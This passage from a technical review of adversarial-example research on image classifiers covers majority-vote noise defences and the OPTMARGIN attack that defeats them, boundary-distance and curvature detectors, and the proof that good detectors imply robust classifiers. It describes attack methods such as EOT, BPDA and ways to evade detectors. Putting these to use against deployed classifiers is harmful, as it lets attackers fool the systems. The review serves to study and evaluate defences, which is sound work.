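where E is the average over all the noise the defence might draw. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so at each step the attacker draws a fresh batch of noise, averages the gradients over the batch and moves accordingly. OPTMARGIN instead draws its vectors once and keeps them until the attack ends.

He and colleagues fixed the vectors to keep the optimisation stable, as Carlini and Wagner had done earlier when attacking a defence based on randomly switching off parts of the network. With fixed vectors, the objective stays the same between steps, and the attacker can tell exactly whether a candidate has succeeded. Drawing new vectors at each step makes each gradient less reliable, but prevents the optimiser from finding an example that works only for one set of vectors.

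Some of OPTMARGIN's failures look like this kind of overfitting. If half of the random copies around an ordinary point were correctly labelled, the chance of 19 random vectors all landing in wrong classes would be about one in 500,000. That calculation doesn't apply to an OPTMARGIN example, because the attack shaped it around those 19 vectors. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network got every OPTMARGIN example wrong without the vote, yet the vote corrected 5% of them. The vote corrected 16% on ImageNet, where the optimiser has far more dimensions in which to fit the example to its vectors. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 6% of the examples correctly even without the vote, so the attack had probably failed on those images, although this is hard to reconcile with the 100% success rate that He and colleagues report for the same network. They did not run EOT, so there is no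 direct measure of how much fresh noise would have helped.

### Computing cost

OPTMARGIN runs the network on 20 copies of the image at each optimisation step, so a step takes about 20 times as much computation as in the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. At the limit of 4,000 steps, that makes 80,000 runs, each with a gradient calculation. The slowest case, on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, took He and colleagues about eight minutes per image on a GeForce GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card.

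They observe that the attacker's work grows by a factor of 20 while the defender's grows by a factor of 100. These are relative increases, and the attacker still does far more total work on any one image than a defender who runs the network 100 times. But the defender has to do the extra work on every input, including benign ones, while the attacker does it only for images worth attacking. Eight minutes is unlikely to deter an attacker who can prepare an image in advance.

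### Independent tests of randomised defences

DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform that reimplements many attacks and defences, includes OPTMARGIN, but DEEPSEC's results are poor evidence about the attack. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) examined four of the platform's attacks and one of its defences and found a significant flaw in each. OPTMARGIN was not among the four, so its implementation may be sound. However, DEEPSEC's results have no error bars, and when Carlini ran the platform's version of FGSM 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

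Carlini also objects that DEEPSEC generates its examples on undefended networks and then tests each defence on them. This is a serious fault when testing adversarial training, because the defended network has different weights. It matters less when testing a majority vote against OPTMARGIN, because the vote uses the same network and the attack already accounts for the noise when it generates the examples.

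Sharad and colleagues ran a more informative test, though without OPTMARGIN. They studied three defences that randomise the image before classifying it:

- Region-based classification, which they cut down from a vote over many noisy copies to a single noisy copy.
- Cropping-rescaling, which averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops and uses a network trained on such crops.
- Randomised squeezing, their own proposal, which adds noise to the image and then applies a denoising step, such as rounding the colour values to fewer levels.

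Against grey-box attackers on ImageNet, region-based classification with noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value correctly labelled 79% of targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 examples but only 34.7% of FGSM examples. This was five times the noise that He and colleagues used on ImageNet, and it lowered accuracy on legitimate images from 69.7% to 64%.

For the white-box test, Sharad and colleagues took 100 ImageNet images and gave each a random target class. They used EOT against cropping-rescaling and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against region-based classification. BPDA runs the defence unchanged but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients. They combined the two methods against randomised squeezing, and all three defences failed.

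More noise slowed the attacks. Against region-based classification, the average probability the network gave the target class reached 0.6 after about 35 steps with noise of up to 0.1, and after about 100 steps with noise of up to 0.2. Without randomness, it reached 0.8 in fewer than 20 steps. High-confidence examples needed a normalised L2 distortion above 0.025 at the lower noise level and above 0.035 at the higher one, compared with less than 0.02 for defences without randomness.

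This test of region-based classification is indirect because it uses one noisy copy instead of a vote over many. Sharad and colleagues argue that a full vote would give the same result, because the attacker can aim to defeat a majority of the copies. That is largely right, and a vote may even help a strong attacker. If the classifier assigns 60% of the noisy copies to the target class, a defence that uses one copy fails 60% of the time, while a vote over thousands of copies fails almost every time.

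Sharad and colleagues suggest that randomness may still be good enough where the attacker has little time or can make only small changes. The time limit would have to be very tight, since 100 steps is a small fraction of OPTMARGIN's limit of 4,000. A strict limit on distortion is a more plausible protection, but on CIFAR-10 OPTMARGIN defeated the vote with an average RMS change of only 1.13 out of 255.

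## Measuring boundary distances and neighbouring classes

The majority vote tests the network at almost a single distance from the input. A noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image differs from it by an RMS distance of about 2.9 on the 0-to-255 scale, and with so many pixel values this distance varies by only about 1% from copy to copy. OPTMARGIN examples win the vote because the wrong label extends beyond that distance in most directions. He and colleagues therefore looked further out, measuring the distance to the decision boundary in many random directions around each input and recording which class lies on the other side.

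### The search

The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose random directions at right angles to one another. For CIFAR-10, He and colleagues used 1,000 of a possible 3,072. For MNIST they used all 784 and searched each one both forwards and backwards, which makes 1,568 searches.
2. Move outward from the input in fixed steps, running the network at each one. The step is an RMS distance of 2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for MNIST.
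3. Stop when the predicted label first changes, and record the distance and the new class.

The search compares each prediction with the network's label for the starting point, whether or not that label is correct, so a defender can run it on any incoming image without knowing the true class. Around an adversarial example, the original class appears as one of the neighbouring classes.

### Reading a sorted-distance plot

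He and colleagues plot the distances for one input as a curve, sorted from shortest to longest, and colour each point by the neighbouring class. A horizontal black line marks the distance from the input to a typical noisy copy in the vote, which is about 2.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for MNIST.

Where the curve is below the line, a noisy copy in that direction would have changed its label. If 30% of the curve is below the line, about 30% of the copies leave the starting class and the vote still returns that class. If most of the curve is below the line and in one colour, the vote switches to that colour's class. This reading is approximate, because a copy can pass all the way through a neighbouring region, and because the vote's noise on MNIST mostly brightens pixels.

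Two test images serve as worked examples. MNIST image 3153 is an 8, which is misclassified as a 5 under OPTBRITTLE and OPTMARGIN and as a 2 under FGSM. CIFAR-10 image 5415 is a deer, which is misclassified as a horse under all three attacks.

Around the OPTBRITTLE versions, the curve stays very low and mostly has the colour of the original class. In most directions, a tiny step turns the "horse" back into a deer, so the vote corrects it easily. The OPTMARGIN curves are higher, so fewer noisy copies leave the wrong class. On MNIST the original class is also less common among the neighbours, so some of the copies that leave the 5 region end up in another wrong class instead of returning to 8.

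### Minimum and median distances

To compare many inputs at once, He and colleagues reduced each curve to its minimum and its median. If the median is above the black line, the starting label stays the same in more than half of the directions out to the distance the vote samples, so the vote will usually return that label.

OPTMARGIN examples generally have median boundary distances above the line, and OPTBRITTLE examples have much shorter distances. FGSM examples also withstand random changes better than OPTBRITTLE ones. Benign images are more robust than any of these groups, which suggests a simple detector that flags any input whose minimum or median distance is too short.

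On MNIST, every threshold He and colleagues considered for either statistic flagged too many benign images or missed too many OPTMARGIN examples. This was true of both the normally trained network and the adversarially trained one. But on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the boundaries around adversarial examples were distinctive.

The distortions reported for the attacks suggest a reason. The straight path from an OPTMARGIN example back to its benign image must re-enter the correct class before it comes within the benign image's own margin. The example's margin is therefore at most its distortion minus the benign image's margin. If OPTBRITTLE's average distortion is a fair estimate of the benign margin, the comparison is as follows (RMS distances, on each dataset's own scale):

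| Network | Benign image's margin | OPTMARGIN example's margin, at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.088 | 0.080 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0.82 | 0.31 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 3.83 | 0.25 | 15 |

On MNIST, an OPTMARGIN example can be about as far from its nearest boundary as a benign image is. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, a benign image is at least 15 times as far from its nearest boundary as an OPTMARGIN example is. The table gives average distances to the nearest boundary, while the search uses random directions, so the plots can't be predicted exactly from the table. The distances are consistent with where the threshold failed and where the boundaries looked distinctive.

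The plots probably also make a threshold look more effective than it is, because He and colleagues left out benign images that the network misclassified, and such images tend to lie closer to the boundary.

### Nearest boundaries and typical ones

In random directions, adversarial training increased the distance from benign images to the decision boundaries on CIFAR-10 but decreased it on MNIST. He et al. conclude that its effect on robustness to random changes is neither always good nor always bad.

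The MNIST result is surprising because adversarial training is supposed to move boundaries away. On the same two networks, OPTBRITTLE's average distortion was 20% higher after adversarial training, so the nearest boundary had moved away even though the boundaries in typical directions had moved closer. If the boundary were flat, both distances would change in the same proportion. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network showed a similar pattern.

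Mickisch and colleagues measured the distance to only the nearest boundary. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they ran DeepFool on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images and averaged the lengths of the changes it found. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, the average margin jumped after the first epoch and then shrank, even while test error was still falling. Training and test images had about the same margins. When the researchers replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples, the margins shrank much less. On MNIST, this adversarial training gave an average L2 margin nearly twice that of standard training.

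If DeepFool became more or less effective during training, that would explain part of the trend. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking the figures with other attacks. Their results on MNIST and those of He and colleagues point in opposite directions, but both can be right because they measure different things.

Mickisch and colleagues cite the random-direction search by He and colleagues as evidence that the decision boundary is close to an image in a few directions and distant in most. This is a fair reading for benign images. They also cite it as evidence that most FGSM examples do not withstand random changes, but He and colleagues found this mainly for OPTBRITTLE examples and reported that FGSM examples were more robust.

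The flat-boundary model gives an estimate of how far a random search overshoots the nearest boundary. Among 1,000 random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the one pointing most directly at the boundary typically moves only 3.24/√3,072, or about 0.058, towards it for each unit travelled. The shortest distance the search finds is then about 17 times the true margin, so a benign CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 0.82 would have a measured minimum distance of about 14. For MNIST, with 1,568 search directions, the shortest distance is about 8 times the margin.

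The search misses the nearest boundary mainly because it tries each direction separately. Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can combine n random directions to find the smallest change that alters the classification. For sufficiently flat boundaries, that change is about √(d/n) times the margin. With 1,000 directions on CIFAR-10, it is 1.75 times the margin, compared with 17 times when the directions are tried one at a time. On MNIST, the 784 directions span the whole space, so combining them could reach the nearest boundary.

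Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 images per network. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the measured distance averaged 1.01 times the predicted distance when the attacker could use a quarter of the dimensions, and 1.10 times when limited to a hundredth of them.

Measurements along directions chosen by an attack differ greatly from those along random directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they used an attack to find the shortest change that altered its label, then the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions.

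The naturally trained network's decision boundary stayed close to most images along both the first and tenth directions. Its accuracy was 95.25% on unaltered images, but changes with an L2 size of 0.25 reduced this to 1.91% along the first direction and 10.48% along the tenth. An adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 90.83% on unaltered images. Changes of the same size reduced this to 79.93% along the first direction and did not reduce it along the tenth.

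Paiton and colleagues then drew 100 random directions from the space spanned by the attack's directions. The boundary was usually close in these too, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added more dimensions. The boundary can still be distant in most directions of the full 3,072-dimensional space. A random direction from the full space has, on average, only 1.6% of its squared length within a given 50-dimensional subspace, so testing a thousand such directions may provide little evidence of a boundary that is close throughout that subspace.

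### Adjacent-class purity

The search also records which class lies beyond each boundary. He et al. summarise this with adjacent-class purity, which for a given k is the share of search directions whose first boundary leads into one of the k most common neighbouring classes.

Suppose ten directions are followed from an image labelled "horse", and six lead into deer, two into dog, one into cat and one into frog. The purity is 0.6 for k = 1, 0.8 for k = 2 and 0.9 for k = 3. If the counts were three, three, two and two, the values would be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Purity does not depend on which class is most common or how far away it is.

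OPTBRITTLE examples had especially high purity, as the worked images suggest, because nearly every direction from them leads back to the original class. Benign images had lower purity on average, but the gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where benign images had higher purity than on MNIST. OPTMARGIN and FGSM examples were much harder to tell from benign images by purity. In a small ImageNet test, the neighbours of FGSM examples resembled those of benign images more closely than the neighbours of the other attacks' examples did.

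High purity helps the majority vote only when the most common neighbouring class is the correct one and is close enough for the noise to reach. OPTBRITTLE examples usually meet both conditions. An attacker who adds a margin puts the correct class out of the noise's reach, even if it is still the most common neighbour.

The normal level of purity also seems to depend on the class and the network. Paiton and colleagues measured the entropy of the neighbouring classes, which is highest when all of them are equally common. On their naturally trained network, benign cars had much less varied neighbours than benign trucks, with an entropy of 1.01 against 1.79. Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes (for deer it went from 1.41 to 1.98) and lowered it for birds and ships. These values don't apply directly to He and colleagues' search, because Paiton and colleagues used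 directions chosen by an attack instead of random ones. But if random directions show similar differences, a purity that is normal for a benign car could look suspicious for a truck, and a defender would have to choose new thresholds after retraining the network.

### Resolution, pixel limits and cost

The search records every distance as a multiple of the step size, so it overshoots the real boundary by up to one step. On the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the step of 2 is more than twice OPTBRITTLE's average distortion. The black line at 2.9 falls between the first two steps, at 2 and 4, so a recorded distance of 4 can mean a boundary at 2.5, which the vote's noise would cross, or one at 3.5, which it would not.

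A small change to the procedure would fix this. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, measure the same distance for an attacker who can see only the predicted label. They move outward in fixed steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halve the last interval to locate the boundary. Six halvings would narrow a 2-unit interval to about 0.03 with six extra runs per direction, while steps that small from the start would take 64 times as many runs.

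Binary search does not find a region that the fixed steps have already jumped over. *Sign-OPT* (2019), a later attack of the same kind, notes that binary search alone works only in a small local region, and that in general a fine-grained search must come first.

He and colleagues use fairly long steps, with L2 lengths of 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 on MNIST (on the 0-to-1 scale). However, a random direction usually meets a boundary at a very shallow angle, so it stays inside even a thin layer for a long way. Under the flat-boundary model, steps along a typical CIFAR-10 direction could skip a wide, flat layer only if it were less than about 0.005 thick. They could more easily miss small isolated pockets.

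Many of the points on these paths are not valid images. A random direction pushes about half of the black pixels in a digit image below 0 at the first step. He and colleagues do not say whether they return such values to the valid range. Paiton and colleagues kept only boundary points within that range, which left at least 40% of their directions on the naturally trained network and at least 60% on the other one. A distance measured outside the range could still help separate benign from adversarial inputs, but it reflects how the network classifies inputs that no camera or scanner could produce.

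The search is also slow. He and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image on a GeForce GTX 1080 in the slowest case, benign images on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network has to run once per step, so searching 1,000 directions with boundaries 60 units away would take 30,000 runs, compared with 100 for their version of the vote. The search ends sooner when boundaries are close, so OPTBRITTLE examples were much faster to measure. A defender would spend the most time on benign images, which are probably most of the traffic.

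He and colleagues suggest using fewer directions, as long as the sample still captures the spread of distances and classes. This should work for the median and for purity. A purity of 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.05 with 100 directions, compared with 0.015 for 1,000. The minimum is more sensitive to the number of directions, because a search that tries fewer is less likely to find a close boundary. In the flat-boundary model, going from 1,000 directions to 100 raises the minimum from about 17 times the margin to about 22 times. Minimum distances are therefore comparable only between searches that use the same number of directions.

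## A detector trained on boundary measurements

On MNIST, every threshold on the minimum or median boundary distance gave many errors when used to separate OPTMARGIN examples from benign images. He et al. therefore trained a small neural network on all the distances and the purity scores. The network runs alongside the image classifier and labels each input as benign or adversarial.

### The network and its training data

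The detector sorts the boundary distances around one input from shortest to longest and passes the list through two one-dimensional convolutional layers. Each layer slides a short row of weights along the list, so it can respond to local features of the sorted curve, such as a flat stretch or a sudden rise. The network then appends the adjacent-class purity for k = 1, 2 and 3, and two fully connected layers use the combined values to decide whether the input is adversarial.

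Sorting throws away the directions, so the detector can use only the shape of the curve and how concentrated the neighbouring classes are. It cannot check whether "deer" is a likely neighbouring class for a given picture.

He and colleagues trained and tested the detector on pairs of images, one benign and one adversarial. For MNIST, they trained on 8,000 pairs for 32 passes and tested on another 2,000. For CIFAR-10, they had only 350 training pairs, which they used for 1,462 passes, and 100 test pairs. They excluded failed attacks and benign images that the classifier mislabelled, so the results don't show how the detector treats natural images that the classifier gets wrong.

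### Errors on four classifiers

Each of the four classifiers had two detectors, one trained on OPTBRITTLE examples and one on OPTMARGIN examples. Each detector was tested on both attacks. The last column is 100% minus the largest error in the row.

| Classifier | Detector trained on | Benign flagged | OPTBRITTLE missed | OPTMARGIN missed | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | OPTBRITTLE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% | 25.9% |
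| MNIST, normal | OPTMARGIN | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% | 90.4% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | OPTBRITTLE | 2.6% | 2.0% | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | OPTMARGIN | 10.3% | 0.4% | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | OPTBRITTLE | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | OPTMARGIN | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | OPTBRITTLE | 0.0% | 2.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
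| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | OPTMARGIN | 3.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 96.4% |

The headline accuracies are 90.4% for MNIST and 96.4% for CIFAR-10. A detector's accuracy depends on the mix of inputs. If a share p of them is adversarial, the accuracy is

1 − (1 − p) · (false positive rate) − p · (share of attacks missed)

This is linear in p, so it is lowest at p = 0 or p = 1. He and colleagues report that lowest value, then choose the best combination of classifier and training attack for each dataset. In both headline results, accuracy is lowest when every input is benign, so 90.4% is the accuracy on ordinary digits with no attacks.

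By the same rule, the majority vote scores 10% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. The comparison slightly favours the detector, since the vote has to return the correct label and the detector only has to raise an alarm. The detector also does more harm on benign digits, flagging nearly one in ten that the classifier had labelled correctly, whereas the vote left accuracy at 99%.

The CIFAR-10 figure comes from very few images. The percentages for the adversarially trained classifier are consistent with 83 test pairs, presumably the ones left from the 100 after filtering, so the 3.6% represents three false alarms. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. With so few images, the gap between 91.6% and 96.4% is also weak evidence that adversarial training helps the detector.

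On each dataset, the detector did better on the classifier whose boundaries were further from benign images (the normally trained one for MNIST, the adversarially trained one for CIFAR-10). He et al. note this pattern but say they have no conclusive explanation for it.

### Transfer between attacks

Detectors trained on OPTBRITTLE examples missed between 40% and 74% of OPTMARGIN examples, but detectors trained on OPTMARGIN examples missed at most 7.4% of OPTBRITTLE examples.

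A detector trained on OPTBRITTLE probably misses many OPTMARGIN examples because their boundary measurements are less extreme. OPTBRITTLE examples have very short boundary distances and nearly all their neighbours in one class, so the detector can separate them from benign images by flagging only extreme cases. A detector trained on OPTMARGIN probably has to flag measurements closer to those of benign images, so it catches OPTBRITTLE examples too but flags more benign images by mistake. On the normal MNIST classifier, the false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 9.6%.

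If that explanation is right, examples with a larger margin than OPTMARGIN's would lie even closer to the benign images, and the defender would have to retrain the detector and probably accept more false alarms. He et al. did not test their trained detectors against OPTMARGIN with a larger ε.

Their results for FGSM, which tends to land well past the boundary, support the same conclusion. They trained and tested the detector on FGSM examples. On the normal MNIST classifier, it flagged 7.0% of benign images and missed 12.8% of attacks. On the normal CIFAR-10 classifier, it flagged 20.0% of benign images and missed 32.9% of attacks. FGSM takes a single gradient step and fools that CIFAR-10 classifier on 82% of images, so it gets past both the classifier and the detector on about 27%. On the adversarially trained classifiers, FGSM produced too few successful examples to train the detector.

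On ImageNet, the detector flagged 39% of benign images and missed 41% of FGSM examples, where random guessing would give 50% for both. The corresponding error rates were 4% and 3% for OPTMARGIN, and 1% and 0% for OPTBRITTLE. These are preliminary figures from 350 training images and 100 test images, far too few to cover a thousand classes. But the gap is large, and FGSM, which the detector handles worst, was not designed to evade detection, although it uses far more distortion than OPTMARGIN.

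### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half of the test images were adversarial, and in most real uses the share would be far smaller. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector matches the best MNIST result, with 9.6% false positives and 7.2% of OPTMARGIN examples missed. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would catch about 93 of the 100 attacks. It would also flag about 9,590 of the 99,900 benign inputs, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

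The table repeats the sum for other rates of attack and for the best CIFAR-10 detector.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Alarms that are real, MNIST | Alarms that are real, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 52% | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.7% |

If one input in 1,000 were an attack, the MNIST detector's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, roughly a hundredth of its current value, for half of the alarms to be real. A defender could reduce false alarms by flagging an input only when the detector's confidence is very high, but this would miss more attacks. He and colleagues took whichever of the detector's two outputs was higher and report no other operating points, so it is unclear how many more attacks would be missed for a given reduction in false alarms.

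### Attackers who know about the detector

None of the attacks in these tests was designed to evade the detector. He et al. leave open whether an attacker could produce adversarial examples whose surrounding boundaries look more like those of benign images.

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to do this against their detector, or an independent confirmation of its error rates. Xugui Zhou reproduced the OPTMARGIN attack and some of the boundary measurements in a 2019 course project at the University of Virginia, but lists training the detector as "not achieved" and gives no reason.

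The lack of a published attack is weak evidence that the detector is robust. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner had already examined ten detectors and concluded that properties believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) contains the closest later test of a trained detector, one that worked from logits. An attack optimised against the classifier and detector together cut the detection rate to 1.7%, and repeatedly retraining the detector on the new examples did not restore detection. In October 2026, *Provable Adversarial Detection* still described detectors, including trained ones, as heuristics that adaptive attackers routinely bypass.

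Boundary distances are harder to attack than logits. The boundary search is slow and gives no useful gradient, so an attacker would need a faster substitute that does, as OPTMARGIN had for the vote. An obvious candidate is to add shifted copies at greater distances and require them to keep the wrong label too.

That would add distortion, and geometry sets a minimum. Since an adversarial example's margin is at most its distortion minus the benign image's margin, matching a benign margin of m takes a distortion of at least 2m. With OPTBRITTLE's average distortion again standing in for the benign margin, the minimum is as follows (RMS distances, on each dataset's own scale):

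| Classifier | Least distortion for an equal margin | OPTMARGIN's distortion |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 7.7 | 4.1 |

On MNIST, OPTMARGIN already uses enough distortion to match a benign image's distance to the nearest boundary. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the attacker would need nearly twice as much distortion as OPTMARGIN used, but the resulting 7.7 out of 255 is still slightly less than FGSM used. These figures do not prove that imitation would work, because matching the whole curve of distances and the purity scores may well take more distortion than matching the nearest boundary. They do mean that the distortion limits common in this research would not prevent it. While attacking a different defence, Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial inputs that withstood random noise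 and still lay close to a boundary, as benign images do.

### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a good enough detector can be turned into a robust classifier. This is a more general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Researchers often treat detection as the easier problem because a detector only has to flag a bad input, not label it correctly.

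Take a system that either labels an input or rejects it. It succeeds on an image x with correct label y, at radius ε, if it meets two conditions:

- It gives x itself the label y.
- For every image within distance ε of x, it either answers y or rejects.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. Now build a classifier that must always answer. Given an input z, which may be adversarial:

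1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects z, search the images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector succeeds on x at radius ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce z. If the detector accepts z, its label is y, by the second condition. If the detector rejects z, the search will find an accepted image within ε/2 of z, because x itself is one. The search may find a different accepted image first, but z is within ε/2 of x, so that image is within ε of x and is also labelled y. The classifier is therefore correct on every change of up to ε/2 to any image on which the detector succeeds at radius ε.

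Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half that number.

The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. The set of accepted images can have any shape, and nobody knows how to search thousands of dimensions efficiently for a point in it. With He and colleagues' detector, each candidate would also need its own slow boundary search. But the construction uses the detector unchanged and needs no further training data.

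Tramèr also proves the converse. If a classifier is correct everywhere within ε/2 of x, and a detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2 of it, then no input within ε of x is both accepted and misclassified. If there were such an input, the midpoint between it and x would be within ε/2 of both. The midpoint would have the wrong label, because the detector accepted the input, and also the correct one, because the classifier is robust around x, which is a contradiction. This detector is an idealised small-ball defence that checks every point in the ball instead of a random sample. It also rejects any benign image around which the classifier is not robust.

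### Using the reduction as a plausibility check

Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector had 90% robust accuracy against L∞ changes of up to 8/255. That would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached about 79%. So if designers claim such a detector, either they have unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification or some attack they did not try defeats it.

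Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. He estimated an upper bound on each detector's robust error by adding its false positive rate, miss rate and ordinary error. Twelve of the detectors implied a classifier much more robust than the best known. One CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, where the best classifier achieved 30%. He thinks this happened mainly because most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks and assumed the results held for all attacks.

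The detector from He and colleagues was not among the 14, but the same calculation applies to it. For its best MNIST result, the errors add up to 9.6% + 7.2% + 1% = 17.8%. OPTMARGIN's average L2 distortion there is 4.4. If the detector were equally good against every attack within that distance, it would imply a classifier with 82% accuracy at half the distance, 2.2. The adversarially trained classifier in Tramèr's comparison scored 72% at 2.1. The detector was built around a normally trained network, so it seems more likely that some untried attack within 4.4 beats it. He and colleagues describe their results as covering only the attacks they studied.

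For the best CIFAR-10 result, the sum gives 81% at an L2 distance of 0.44. This is plausible, because the best classifier in the comparison still had 66% at 0.85. The check can expose an implausibly good claim, but passing it is not evidence that a detector works.

### What the reduction does not rule out

Under this argument, detectors can still have a real advantage, because the radius halves when a detector is converted into a classifier. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 66% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.85, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2.0. A detector with 66% robust accuracy at 1.7 would be consistent with these results and far better than the classifier at that distance.

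The other gap is running time, because the reduction does not rule out an efficient detector where every equally robust classifier is impractically slow. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether extra computation can improve robustness. He doubts it, because adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that robustness is limited by data rather than computing power. Results for defences with a mathematical guarantee also fit his theorem closely. One such classifier has 39% guaranteed accuracy at an L∞ distance of 4/255, and a separate detector has 37% at 8/255.

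The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover adversarial patches, where the attacker repaints one small area and the usual measure of size breaks that rule. It also doesn't cover attackers who may submit any input. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study that case and prove a computationally efficient equivalence. However, their "mitigating" defender may flag an input instead of answering it, so their result does not supply the fast classifier that Tramèr's lacks.

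In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) applied the converse construction in practice. Their learner receives the unlabelled, possibly altered test images before choosing a model, and it may reject inputs near the boundary. On CIFAR-10 it reached 73.9% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier. The figures are not quite comparable, since rejecting an altered image counts as a success only in the first.

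Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) criticise that scoring rule, which Tramèr also uses, in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. They object that rejection can cause problems, for instance when a self-driving car cannot read a speed limit sign and needs a person to step in. Their example is CCAT, an MNIST defence that rejects inputs on which the classifier has low confidence. At an L∞ distance of 0.4, it scores 75.5% under the usual rule and rejects only 1.8% of unaltered digits. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, changing pixel values by at most 0.02 can make it reject the image, so an attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering needs only tiny changes.

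## Curvature and persistence of the label near an input

The detector that He and colleagues trained runs the network thousands of times per image to trace the boundary in many directions. Two other statistics each reduce the geometry near an input to a single number: the average curvature of the nearby decision boundary, and the amount of random noise that can be added to the input before its label changes.

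### Defining curvature

The curvature of a curve at a point is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there. A straight line has curvature 0. A decision boundary in many dimensions can bend differently in each direction. At a given point, the plane containing a direction v tangent to the boundary and the perpendicular to the boundary cuts the boundary in a curve. The curvature of that curve at that point is the boundary's curvature along v.

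In 2018, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, calculated this from the class scores. Let F be the score of a neighbouring class minus the score of the input's current class, so that the boundary between them is where F = 0. At a boundary point z, the curvature along v is

κ(z, v) = vᵀ H v / ( ‖v‖² · ‖∇F(z)‖ )

Here ∇F is the gradient of F, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives at z. With this choice of F, positive curvature means the boundary bends around the input, as the surface of a ball bends around a point inside it. Negative curvature means the boundary bends away from the input, as the surface of a ball bends away from a point outside it.

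### Boundaries near natural images

Fawzi and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they found the nearest boundary point and calculated the curvature there along a full set of perpendicular directions. The curvature was close to zero in most directions. In the few where it was noticeable, it was mostly negative but sometimes positive. They found the same bias towards negative curvature in other networks and on ImageNet.

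If the boundary bends away from a natural image, it bends around a point just across it, as it must for a majority vote to correct a minimal adversarial example. The earlier estimate for a ball extends to this case if the average curvature κ̄ replaces 1/R. For noise of length L, with standard deviation s in any one direction, an example with margin m keeps its wrong label on a share of noisy copies equal to about

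Φ( (m − L²κ̄/2) / s )

With two classes, the vote therefore restores the original label when m is less than L²κ̄/2. This illustrative calculation is most accurate when the bending is spread over many directions. If a few directions account for most of the bending, the effect varies from copy to copy.

The strongly curved directions are largely the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues extracted 200 of these directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary also curved strongly along the leading directions near other images. On LeNet, adversarial perturbations had 64% of their length in the space spanned by the 200 directions, compared with 25% for random perturbations. Noise confined to this space also caused more misclassifications than the same amount of noise outside it. An attack can therefore concentrate on a small set of sensitive directions, while random noise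 lies mostly outside them.

### A detector based on average curvature

The preprint *Classification regions of deep neural networks* uses the asymmetry to test whether an image has been attacked. The average curvature of the decision boundary should be negative near a natural image and positive near one that an attack has just pushed over the boundary. The sign changes because the attacked image is on the other side of the same bend.

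On LeNet, the average curvature had the expected sign for 97% of natural images and 96% of perturbed ones. On NiN, the figures were 94% and 93%. The table of these results reverses the two signs, which contradicts the text and is probably a misprint.

Calculating every curvature is too slow for large images, so the detector estimates the average from random directions:

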